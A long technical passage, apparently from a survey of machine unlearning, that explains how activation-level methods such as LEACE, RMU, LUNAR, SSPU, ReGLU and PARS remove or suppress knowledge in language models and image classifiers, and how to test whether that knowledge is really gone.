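In the example, the gate could open when the first coordinate exceeds 2, halfway between the two means. Mahmood and colleagues use such a gated edit to damp a subject's direction. Gating becomes more important as requests accumulate, because removing three directions for each of 1,000 people from every prompt would take up to 3,000 of Llama 3 8B's 4,096 dimensions. But the edit then depends on the gate. If a prompt uses a nickname or another language and its first coordinate is only 1.9, the edit isn't applied.

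### What LEACE proves, and where the proof stops

Most runtime edits come with no guarantee, but *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proves that its edit prevents any linear classifier from detecting a concept at the layer where the developer applies the edit.

The proof rests on the mean hidden states of two groups, "about the subject" and "not about the subject". Belrose and colleagues show that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the group if and only if the two means are equal. For any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that classifiers normally minimise, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If the means are equal, the classifier therefore does no better than one that makes the same prediction every time.

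Many edits can make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the directions in that space that correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With only two groups, P removes at most one direction.

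If the three coordinates in the earlier example are uncorrelated and the groups are the same size, LEACE sets the first coordinate to its overall mean of 2 for every prompt, so (4, 2, 1) becomes (2, 2, 1). If the coordinates are correlated, LEACE replaces the first with the best linear prediction from the other two, which preserves more of the original hidden state than a constant would.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT, an older language model, by erasing gender from its representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

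*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not extend to AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. A linear score can still do better than chance on this measure when the groups have equal means. For example, if prompts about the subject score 0, 0 and 3, and all others score 1, both means are 1, but a prompt about the subject has the lower score two-thirds of the time.

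A nonlinear reader can do much better than a linear one. Suppose that prompts about the subject land at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and other prompts land at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with each point equally likely within its group. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. Yet the product of the two coordinates is always 1 for prompts about the subject and −1 for the others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear reader without damaging the hidden states, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

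After an edit at one layer, the next attention block combines hidden states from several tokens, and the MLP block applies a nonlinear function to the result. If the software edits only the last token's hidden state, the hidden states for the tokens of *The Shining* still contain clues about its author. Even if it edits the hidden state of every token, a later layer may be able to reconstruct the answer by combining clues that a linear classifier could not use individually.

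Belrose and colleagues' partial remedy is *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer. Each edit changes what later layers receive, so they work from the first layer to the last, fitting each edit to states that already reflect the earlier ones. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing random subspaces of the same size made no difference, so the model relies heavily on part-of-speech information. Every sentence involves grammar, however, and Belrose and colleagues left narrower concepts, which would include individual people, to future work.

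### When two subjects overlap

LEACE minimises the total change to the hidden states, but a small change can still affect something the model should keep. Let the unit vectors u and w be the directions of the subject to remove and a neighbouring subject to keep. Suppose they overlap, with cosine u · w = 0.6.

Removing u from the neighbour's direction w leaves w − 0.6u, whose squared length is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the neighbour loses 36% of its squared length. The developer can spare the neighbour by removing only the part of u that is at right angles to w, but that leaves 0.6w, which is 36% of the target's squared length. With projections at right angles, like these two, the fraction that the neighbour loses in the first case and the target keeps in the second is the square of the cosine between u and w.

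An *oblique* projection, which subtracts at a slant, can remove all of u and leave w unchanged:

h′ = h − (a · h)u, where a = (u − 0.6w) / 0.64

Here a · u = 1 and a · w = 0, so u becomes zero and w stays the same, but other hidden states can be distorted. For example, the unit vector that lies in the plane of u and w, perpendicular to w and on the same side of it as u, becomes −0.75w. It therefore gains a false component along the neighbour's direction, w. This distortion grows as the angle between u and w shrinks.

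Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/64, so a cosine of 0.6 would rarely arise by chance. It suggests that the two subjects share something the model represents, such as a profession or a genre. Tang and colleagues measure the overlap between whole subspaces by taking the dot product of every forget direction with every retain direction. A developer can do this before making any edit to find out whether a subject will be hard to separate.

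Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, developed a way to protect the retained subspace in image classifiers. They run SVD separately on activations from the class to forget and from the classes to keep, which gives projections P_f and P_r. They then remove the shared part from the forget projection:

P_dis = P_f(I − P_r)

Kodge and colleagues write hidden states as rows. For the column vectors used above, the edit is

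h′ = h − (I − P_r)P_f h

It projects the hidden state onto the forget space, discards whatever part of the result lies in the retain space, and subtracts the rest.

With every SVD direction included at full strength, both projections would cover the entire space and P_dis would be zero. Kodge and colleagues therefore weight each direction by its share s of the variance:

λ = αs / ((α − 1)s + 1)

A larger α gives more weight to minor directions. For the cat class in one small network, an α of 100 for the retain space and 3 for the forget space worked best. A direction with 2% of the variance then gets a weight of 0.67 if it belongs to the retain space but only 0.06 if it belongs to the forget space. The method therefore protects even minor features of the classes to keep and removes mainly the major features of the class to forget.

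The protection is incomplete, though. With full-strength projections, the edit does not change a hidden state's coordinates inside the retain space, but it can still move the state at right angles to that space. In the example with cosine 0.6, w keeps its full length along its own direction and gains a perpendicular component, which later layers may respond to.

On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Kodge and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on the forgotten class from 80.6% to 0.2% and accuracy on the other classes from 80.0% to 78.5%. It needed only about 1,500 images.

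### R-MUSE

R-MUSE uses the same kind of protection at runtime. Li and colleagues build a retain subspace by comparing step-by-step solutions with short direct answers, so it represents reasoning in general. They then combine it with a gate g and the main recall-versus-refusal direction v:

update = g · (I − P_r)vvᵀh

The gate stays closed if a large enough share of the hidden state lies in the reasoning subspace, so it doesn't directly test whether a question concerns someone in the forget set.

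R-MUSE rotates the hidden state towards the direction of this update instead of subtracting the update, without changing the state's length. The angle depends on how far the state is from typical refusals. At full strength, the state points exactly along the target direction and keeps nothing of its original direction, so the rotation replaces the representation of the question instead of removing the subject from it.

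Li and colleagues tested R-MUSE on personal profiles with pictures. They measured accuracy on questions and also *leakage*, which is how often the model's written reasoning reveals the forgotten fact, as judged by text matching and another AI model. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after forgetting 5% of the profiles:

| Method | Accuracy, forget set | Accuracy, retain set | Accuracy, celebrities | Leakage, forget set |
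|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.7% | 54.1% | 60.8% | 82.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 54.4% | 49.1% | 55.6% | 73.2% |
| NPO | 55.6% | 52.6% | 59.5% | 74.3% |
| R-MUSE | 32.5% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 48.2% |
| R-MUSE without retain subspace and gate | 36.0% | 34.0% | 37.0% | 54.0% |

R-MUSE removes far more of the subject than the two output losses do, with almost no damage to the rest. The fact that should be forgotten still appears in the reasoning about half the time, though. The last row shows that protection is essential, but Li and colleagues removed the retain subspace and the gate together, so the gate alone might account for most of the benefit.

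### Clamping sparse-autoencoder features

Farrell and colleagues found that the natural way to suppress an SAE feature, setting it to zero whenever it becomes active, is ineffective. They tested the evolution feature on Google's Gemma 2B with a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats. With the feature at zero, the model still gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 0.99. That probability started to fall only when they *clamped* the feature to a negative value, between about −10 and −15. At around −20, the model gave answer C a probability above 0.99.

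The feature's highest natural value on the benchmark text was 10.88, so the effective clamp was nearly twice as large, with the opposite sign. This is hard to describe as removing knowledge, because zeroing the feature should have been enough if it had been the model's only route to the answer. The model also switched to one particular wrong answer instead of guessing. When Farrell and colleagues reordered the options, the clamp changed the answer in 19 of the 24 possible orders.

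On the newer Gemma 2 2B, clamping 10 to 20 features removed much of the WMDP biology knowledge that the model had reliably shown. Another method, RMU, trains the model's weights to misdirect activations. At a similar level of forgetting, clamping reduced performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but increased the loss on ordinary web text less.

Khoriaty and colleagues tried to reduce the side effects by clamping less often. Their first variant, Clamp Prime, raises the threshold slightly, so a barely active feature no longer triggers the clamp. Their second, Refusal Clamp, uses the selected features only as a detector. When one of them exceeds the threshold, the software clamps a single different feature, which an automated labelling tool had associated with refusal. These are their best results on Gemma 2 2B, where guessing would give 25%:

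| Method | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | Unrelated subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two columns into one score, on which Refusal Clamp beats RMU by 0.82 to 0.81. A gap this small doesn't settle which method is better, because each figure comes from the best of several settings and Refusal Clamp does more damage to unrelated subjects. The name "Refusal Clamp" is also misleading, because the clamp sets the refusal feature to −500, which should push the model away from refusing. Under an adversarial prompt on one test question, the model produced gibberish. The method more likely works because a very large vector disrupts the hidden state whenever the detector fires.

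More recent work changes the SAE itself. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) examines the number of features, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive SAEs to make unlearning more selective. SSPU instead uses SAE features to guide changes to the model's weights.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Image classes are an easier test than people or topics because each class has a clear boundary and retraining a reference model is practical. Fang and colleagues insert a projection just before a classifier's last layer and freeze the original weights. Their method, LOFT, learns a subspace that captures as much variation as possible from the retained images and as little as possible from the forgotten ones, then discards everything outside it. When LOFT removed four of 200 classes, accuracy on new images of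 those classes fell from 74.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 74.5% to 74.3%.

LOFT did worse when the forget set was 1,000 random training images, which had no subspace of their own. Accuracy on new images fell to 68.1%, compared with 75.0% for the retrained reference.

In *Representation Unlearning*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) train a small network at the same point in the model. One term in its loss penalizes changes to the representations of retained images, and another pulls the representation of each forgotten image towards the dataset's average. This is a learned version of setting a coordinate to its mean, applied to the entire hidden state.

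*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) also uses activations, but to choose which weights to shrink. It runs the images to be forgotten through the classifier, finds the units in the late layers that respond most strongly, and shrinks the weights into and out of those units, repeating this for up to 20 rounds. UnAct uses no contrast set, so a unit that responds to every class can also score highly, although in practice the top units were mostly specific to the class to be forgotten.

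On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, UnAct reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 93.3% to zero. Accuracy on the other classes was 95.6%, the same as in a retrained model. Five example images worked almost as well as the full class. On a vision transformer, scoring units by their activity left the class almost intact. Muizz and colleagues had to score each unit by how much it contributed to the class's output instead, since a unit can be very active without having much effect on the answer.

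Muizz and colleagues also tried setting the forgotten class's output score to zero. By their measure, this came as close to the retrained model as UnAct did. After either edit, a linear probe could still identify the forgotten class from the hidden states almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The accuracy figures therefore show that the classifier no longer predicts the class, but they are weak evidence that its hidden states no longer represent the class.

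### Anyone with the weights can drop the edit

A runtime intervention leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who holds them can run the model without the edit. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge is still in the weights, and Khoriaty and colleagues say their edit is trivial to remove for an attacker who has the weights. These methods therefore suit companies that keep their weights private and offer the model only through an online service, not those that release their weights. They also seem unlikely to satisfy a court that, like the one in Munich, treats the model itself as containing the protected work.

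The same property lets a company that runs its own model reverse an edit that turns out to be harmful, and handle each request with a small separate module instead of storing another copy of the model. LOFT's projection for the four classes had 192,000 numbers, under 1% of the network's size, and took a quarter of a second to compute once the activations were available.

A developer can sometimes make the edit permanent. If an ungated projection comes just before a linear layer with weights A, editing the hidden state and then applying the layer gives the same result as changing the weights:

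A(I − UUᵀ)h = [A(I − UUᵀ)]h

Kodge and colleagues do this at every linear and convolutional layer, so their model has no separate step to switch off. A gated edit can't become a single matrix, because it treats some prompts differently from others. If the developer changes only one layer, the earlier layers still compute the subject's representation. An attacker can no longer delete the edit, but could still read the hidden states before that layer or train a replacement layer.

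## What happens when the loss is defined on activations and the weights are changed?

Instead of editing hidden states at runtime, a developer can train the model to produce the edited states by itself. Many methods, including RMU, do this by treating the distance between the hidden states and a target as a loss, so they are activation-level and loss-based at once. Several of them fit one formula:

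L = E_F ‖h(x) − target(x)‖² + α · E_R ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the hidden state at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the hidden state at the same layer in a frozen copy of the original model. The first term moves hidden states on the forget set towards the target. The second term, scaled by α, keeps hidden states on the retain set close to their original values.

This loss does not include the model's answer. Layers above the chosen one have no effect on h(x), so gradient descent does not change their weights. They keep whatever they stored about the subject, and the method works only by changing their inputs.

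### RMU sends every forgotten text to the same random point

Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) alongside the WMDP benchmark. Its target is the same for every text in the forget set:

target = c · u

The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets the target's length. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr 7B, a 32-layer model, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. The forget set was WMDP's biology papers and cybersecurity documents, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. They trained only layer 7 and the two layers below it, for 500 steps. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 28.8%, close to guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

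If training reached its target exactly, every token of a biology question would have the same hidden state at layer 7, and the output of the later layers could not depend on which question was asked. In practice, a small error remains around c · u. Dang and colleagues show that, for small random errors, the word scores scatter around values that do not depend on the question, which would explain why RMU models often produce nonsense. As they expected, the highest word score at each step was usually lower after RMU than before.

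The same reasoning explains why automated searches for a jailbreak fail against RMU. These searches follow the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the prompt, and that gradient almost vanishes when the hidden state barely depends on the prompt. If such a search fails, that is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone, especially as RMU leaves the later layers unchanged. In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Arditi and Chughtai found that the change RMU makes is mostly shallow.

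Only the forget texts make RMU specific to a subject, because u has nothing to do with biology. An earlier version of the method, called CUT, did use a meaningful direction:

target = h₀(x) + c · (novice − expert)

CUT's direction is the difference between the hidden states for two prompts, one telling the model it is a novice at a topic such as penetration testing and the other telling it that it is an expert. With CUT, Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. These figures come from a separate experiment, so the comparison is rough, but the novice-expert direction seems to have worked almost no better than a random one.

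CUT also damaged the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues had collected retain texts on ordinary biology and computing, but found that the method worked better with Wikipedia, because texts too close to the forget set could reteach the model the unlearned material. With Wikipedia as the retain set, little in the loss separates hazardous virology from harmless virology.

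### Why the scale and the layer matter

Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment at each layer from 3 to 31, keeping c at 6.5. RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 but not from layer 11 upwards. In the early layers, hidden states on the forget set start out shorter than 6.5, and training lengthens them until they approach the target. In the later layers they are already longer than 6.5, training hardly moves them, and the loss does not converge.

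A likely reason is that adding one large vector to every forget-set state is easier than reaching a shorter target, which requires cancelling a long hidden state that differs from token to token. If so, RMU works more by masking the old representation than by deleting it.

A larger c forgets faster but costs more general knowledge. The suitable value also rises with depth, because disturbing a later layer changes the output less. Dang and colleagues' *Adaptive RMU* therefore scales the target to each hidden state:

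target = β · ‖h₀(x)‖ · u

With β = 5, a hidden state of length 4 gets a target of length 20. This scaling lowered accuracy on hazardous biology by an average of 15.6 percentage points more than RMU did across layers 11 to 31. At layer 7, where RMU already worked, the scaling lowered hazardous biology accuracy to 23.7% and MMLU accuracy to 55.0%. The developer still has to find β by trial and error, but no longer needs a separate c for each layer.

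### The target can change unrelated behaviour

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, asked what happens if the target direction has a meaning of its own. They trained a linear probe to tell two kinds of prompt apart, such as harmful and harmless instructions, and used its normalised weights as a direction v:

target = h₀(x) + c · v

These are their results for Llama 3 8B after unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity:

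| Direction added | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
| Random | 34.0% | 62.7% | 4.8% |
| Refusal | 31.8% | 62.5% | 100.0% |

The two unlearned models have almost the same standard scores, yet one of them refuses every harmless request in the test. Unlearning can also reduce refusals of harmful requests, which fell from 98.1% to 1.9% when the target was the original hidden state minus its component along the refusal direction. A developer trying to make a model safer could end up with one that complies with nearly any dangerous request outside the forget set.

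The effect probably spreads so far because the retain set consists of Wikipedia text. Instructions look quite different from that text, and nothing in the loss keeps the hidden states from changing on them.

Random directions are safer, though not harmless. In one test on positive film reviews, Mistral 7B with a random target gave an answer that was neither "positive" nor "negative" 93% of the time. The direction also has to stay fixed. When Dang and colleagues drew a new one at every step, Zephyr's WMDP accuracy fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, whereas a fixed direction lowered it to 26.5%. This is expected because squared distance is smallest at the average of the targets and random directions average to zero, so the loss is lowest when the hidden state stays where it started.

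Adding the direction v at runtime, without changing the weights, altered the model's behaviour but did not produce selective unlearning. Scores on WMDP and MMLU either did not change or fell together. The selectivity therefore comes from training on two sets of text, and the direction mainly causes side effects. Dang and colleagues accept that their method may only mask the knowledge.

### LUNAR aims for "I cannot answer"

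Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, choose a destination where the model already behaves as they want. They collect reference prompts that the model declines to answer, either dangerous requests or questions about invented countries and creatures. The target shifts the forget set by the difference between the two averages:

r = average of a₀ over reference prompts − average of a₀ over the forget set

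target = a₀(x) + r

Here a₀ is the original output of the MLP block at one layer, not the whole hidden state. *TULIP* includes a version with a coefficient on r that sets how far the activations move. Shen and colleagues choose the layer where the model's replies most resemble a plain statement that it lacks the information and least resemble a refusal on safety grounds.

LUNAR trains only the matrix that holds the value vectors of the MLP's lookup table. Hong and colleagues take these vectors to store facts, and in their experiments output losses left them effectively unchanged. LUNAR does change them, but its loss only requires the new vectors to add r to the output, and they could meet this requirement without losing the fact.

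The block's output is linear in that matrix, so the best matrix has an exact formula:

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀA

The rows of H are the inputs to the matrix for every token in both sets, the rows of A are the target outputs, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Inverting a matrix this large takes a lot of compute, so Shen and colleagues use gradient descent in practice.

The shift moves activations from a starting point specific to the subject to a generic destination. Adding the same r to everything preserves the differences within the forget set. If two people's birthplaces produced different activations before the shift, they differ in the same way afterwards. So at its own layer, a perfectly trained LUNAR would erase less than a perfectly trained RMU, which sends every text to one point.

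Shen and colleagues tested whether an attacker could undo the shift by subtracting r again. Word overlap with the right answers was zero for two models and 0.16 for Qwen2 7B. They suggest that training never quite reaches its target, so subtracting r does not restore the original activations. This defence is fragile because an attacker might estimate the actual shift more accurately.

On questions about invented contracts, LUNAR scored 7.8 for Llama 2 7B on a combined measure of forgetting and retention where zero is ideal. DPO scored 22.8, and a reference model fine-tuned without the forgotten contracts scored 34.1. The measure favors answers about the forgotten contracts that share no words with the correct ones. When asked for a contract's date, the reference model generates a made-up date, which can overlap with the true one by chance, while the LUNAR model responds that it cannot determine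 the date. Users may well prefer LUNAR's response, but scoring so much better than the reference model means that LUNAR behaves differently from a model that was never trained on the contracts.

### SSPU limits which weights can move

A subject subspace can also restrict the training itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, find one with a sparse autoencoder. Among the features that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set, they take the K strongest. They also take the K features that are least active on the forget set. The decoder directions of the first group, made orthogonal to one another, form the subject subspace U, and those of the second form an "irrelevant" subspace V. Their method, SSPU, sets a random target inside V:

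target = γ · VVᵀr / ‖VVᵀr‖

where r is a random vector and γ sets the length. To the usual two terms it adds a third:

λ · Σ ‖(I − UUᵀ)(p − p₀)‖²

Here p is a weight matrix in training and p₀ is its original value, so the penalty applies to any part of the change that lies outside the subject subspace. The trained matrices take the hidden state as input, so if their changes stayed entirely inside U, their output would be the same as before for any hidden state with no component in U. The limit on the weights is mainly what makes SSPU specific to the subject, since the destination is again random.

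Two details of the target are doubtful. The construction does not force V to be orthogonal to U, and a feature that is inactive on the forget set may be inactive on most text. SSPU also draws a new r for every batch. If those draws average to zero, the target does too, and training shrinks the hidden states instead of redirecting them.

Wang and colleagues tested SSPU on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, with MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) to check for damage:

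| Model and method | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 37.6% | 56.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 46.0% | 68.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 26.2% | 26.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SSPU | 26.1% | 62.4% | 23.4% |

On the small model, both methods performed similarly, ending up within about two points of guessing. On the larger one, RMU severely damaged the model, while SSPU preserved most of its general knowledge but not its mathematical ability.

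The limit on the weights accounts for much of that protection. With K = 100 and no penalty, Llama's MMLU score fell to 24.2%. With λ = 0.001, it stayed at 63.6%, and the cybersecurity score was 29.3%. Raising λ to 0.01 preserved slightly more general knowledge but left the cybersecurity score at 41.4%, so the model had forgotten little of the subject. Showing that the subject's own directions also matter would require comparing them with a random subspace of the same size.

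### ReGLU starts the update in forget-heavy directions

Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, use activations to decide where the weights change and an output loss to decide how. Their method, ReGLU, builds on LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so their product can write only to a few directions, here between 8 and 32. LoRA normally starts from random values. ReGLU instead starts from directions in which the layer's output is large on the forget set and small on the retain set. It finds them as the top eigenvectors of

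C = (1 − β) · C_F − β · C_R

where C_F and C_R record how much the outputs extend in each direction on the two sets. Suppose β is 0.3, and the mean squared output along one direction is 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set. That direction scores 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5. A direction with 5 and 10 scores only 0.5, even though the forget set uses it more. If Q holds the winning directions, training begins with B = Q and A = QᵀW₀, so the update acts only on the part of the output that lies along them.

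A penalty then discourages the update from drifting towards the retain set:

L = L_forget + γ · L_retain + λ · ‖BᵀP‖²

The columns of P are the main directions of the retain set's outputs. The update can only add combinations of B's columns, so it would add nothing along P if BᵀP were zero. Training only approximates this condition. On a scale where 1 means fully orthogonal, B scored 0.87 with the penalty and 0.82 without it. Random directions in a space this large would score above 0.99, so the update still overlaps with the retained subspace far more than it would by chance.

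The forget loss is generic, and Xiao and colleagues tried both GradDiff and the inverted hinge loss, keeping only models that retained at least 95% of their original utility. With GradDiff on Zephyr 7B, average accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions was 47.7% with ordinary LoRA and 35.1% with ReGLU. Using only ReGLU's starting directions gave 39.9%, and using only its penalty gave 40.4%, so both contribute. On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, the inverted hinge loss with ReGLU passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality on the 10% split but fell far short of it on the 5% split. Choosing better directions helps unlearning with an output loss, but evidently not reliably.

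### PARS trains against a reader

The methods so far either pick a destination for the hidden states or limit the directions of the update. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, do neither. Their method, PARS, trains probes to read the forgotten text from the hidden states while training the model to defeat them. Each probe φ is a decoder that tries to predict the next token of the text from the hidden state at one layer. Its loss, averaged over the text, is

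L_probe = E_F[−log p_φ(next token | hidden state)]

The model's own objective is then

minimise L_forget + α · L_retain − β · (average L_probe over the chosen layers)

with the probes trained to make L_probe as small as they can. The minus sign rewards the model for making even a well-trained probe fail. L_forget is NPO, so PARS combines an output loss with an activation loss. Reisizadeh and colleagues attach probes at four layers, for example layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of Llama 2 7B.

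PARS subtracts a loss, as gradient ascent does, but unlike gradient ascent it has a stopping point, provided the probes stay fully trained as the model changes. A probe can always give every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which for 128,000 tokens means a loss of log 128,000 ≈ 11.8, so a fully trained probe never does worse than that. If the probes are not updated enough, training can raise their loss by moving the model's hidden states to where those particular probes misread them, leaving the information present for a new probe to find.

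PARS needs no estimate of a subject subspace, because the probes find whatever directions carry the text. Its weakness is that the loss covers every token, so training pushes the model to hide ordinary English words as well as the facts to be forgotten, and only the retain loss counteracts this. Training takes two to three times as long as NPO, and Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the resulting models resist most attacks at least as well as those produced by the other methods they tested.

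### Subtracting a subspace of the weights

UNLEARN and QR-Erase also use low-rank structure, but they look for it in the weights. They identify the component of a weight matrix that serves a particular task and subtract it:

W′ = W − T

A subspace of activations is a set of directions in which a hidden state can point. A weight component such as T is a set of routes, each of which reads one direction and writes another. In the simplest case,

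T = s · baᵀ

so the layer measures how far the hidden state extends along a and adds that amount of b, multiplied by s. With s = 3 and a · h = 2, this route adds 6b. Subtracting T removes those six units. If an attention block adds another 4b, that contribution survives, whereas projecting b out of the hidden state afterwards would remove all ten.

The two approaches meet when a developer folds a runtime projection into the next linear layer:

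W(I − UUᵀ) = W − WUUᵀ

The folded projection also subtracts a low-rank component, but that component contains everything the layer does with the subject's directions, including for other subjects. A component fitted to a task can be narrower, because it can leave other uses of the same directions unchanged. Both leave the hidden state that enters the layer unchanged.

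## What does it mean for knowledge to be gone from the representations and not only from the answers?

The methods described so far can stop a model from naming the author of *The Shining*, but a wrong answer leaves open what the model still holds. There are four standards for saying that the knowledge has gone, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- The model does not say it.
- Its hidden states do not reveal it to a probe.
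- Brief further training does not bring it back.
- Nobody can tell the model from the retrained reference.

Knowledge is suppressed if the model only stops giving it in answers, and attenuated if the hidden states also carry a weaker trace of it. Showing that it has been removed requires comparing the model with the reference. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar three-level scale, whose top level is equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. None of the gradient-based methods it reviews reached that level.

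### Passing one standard and failing the next

A model can stop giving the right answer while its hidden states still encode it. Reisizadeh and colleagues used NPO to make Llama 2 7B unlearn a set of BBC news articles, then asked it what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The model answered 2004, but a probe on layer 28 still produced the right year, 2005.

Hiding a fact from probes does not guarantee that it stays forgotten either. PARS trains the model to defeat such probes, and on the same question the probe produced only nonsense. The PARS model's score for continuing the news articles word for word was 0.9, compared with 56.3 before unlearning. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set, it rose to 26.8. The NPO model's score rose from 0.3 to 41.5, so PARS made the articles harder to recover, but not impossible.

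A model can also resist relearning and still differ from the reference. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep. Restoring the copy saved before this training leaves no forgotten facts to recover, because that copy never saw either set. But its loss on the facts to keep was 6.6, against 2.4 for the reference.

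The tests on hidden states and relearning also need the reference as a baseline, because fine-tuning on the forget set would teach some of it to a model that had never seen it. Ren and colleagues describe the same problem with attacks that optimise the input vectors directly instead of choosing words. These attacks can make a model produce text it never learned. A test's result should therefore be judged by how much more it recovers from the unlearned model than from the reference. Reisizadeh and colleagues give no relearning score for a retrained model, so part of the 26.8 may be new learning.

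### How an output can hide what the hidden state holds

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that a model's answers can show no knowledge of a subject while its hidden states remain arbitrarily far from ones without that knowledge. The final matrix gives each word w the score u(w) · h, where h is the hidden state. If h moves a distance t along a direction v, that score changes by t times u(w) · v. Word probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so if u(w) · v is the same for every word, the output stays the same however large t is.

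Their measure of how nearly this holds is

ε = min over λ of (max over w of |u(w) · v − λ|)

which is half the gap between the largest and smallest values of u(w) · v. When ε is zero, the output ignores v completely.

Take a yes-or-no question and a hidden state with two coordinates, h = (h₁, h₂). Let u(yes) = (1, 3) and u(no) = (−1, 3). The scores are

yes: h₁ + 3h₂

no: −h₁ + 3h₂

Suppose unlearning has set h₁ to 0, but h₂ is still 2 when the true answer is yes and −2 when it is no. The two scores are then equal, both 6 or both −6, so the model gives each word a probability of one half. But a probe that uses the sign of h₂ still gets every answer right.

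For the general case, Reisizadeh and colleagues split the hidden state into parts:

h = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average hidden state, S is the fact, and μ_S is the average position along v for that fact. The term ζ is random noise along v with variance τ², and ξ is everything at right angles to v. The theorem uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. It gives a lower bound for the hidden state and an upper bound for the output word:

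I(S; h) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; output | context) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

N is the entropy power, which for a normal distribution equals the variance. If μ_S is normal with variance 9 and the noise has variance 1, the hidden state carries at least ½ log 10 ≈ 1.15 nats of information about the fact (a nat is 1.44 bits). With ε = 0.01, the output carries at most 0.0009 nats. Spreading μ_S more widely raises the lower bound for the hidden state without limit, while the upper bound for the output stays at zero if ε is zero.

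The theorem proves that the gap is possible, but not that NPO or any other method produces it. The original model could answer the question, so its output matrix responded to whatever carried the answer. To create the gap at the output matrix, unlearning would have to change the matrix or move the information to a direction that the matrix nearly ignores. A matrix with 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns will rarely ignore any direction completely. The layers between the probe and the output could also keep the information out of the answer, as Hong and colleagues' restoration experiments suggest.

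The theorem also requires noise that is independent of the context, but in an ordinary transformer the context completely determines the hidden state. Given the context, the sampled word therefore adds no information about the fact, even if the model answers every question correctly, so the upper bound is a poor measure of leakage. The lower bound falls to zero for a fact with only a few possible values, because such a fact has zero entropy power. The two-coordinate example makes the same point without the theorem's assumptions.

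### Matching the reference

Equivalence to retraining is a statement about probabilities, because two training runs on the same data give slightly different weights. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual definition. For every set A of possible weights,

Pr[retrained model in A] ≤ eᵃ · Pr[unlearned model in A] + δ

Pr[unlearned model in A] ≤ eᵃ · Pr[retrained model in A] + δ

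with a and δ small. If a = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

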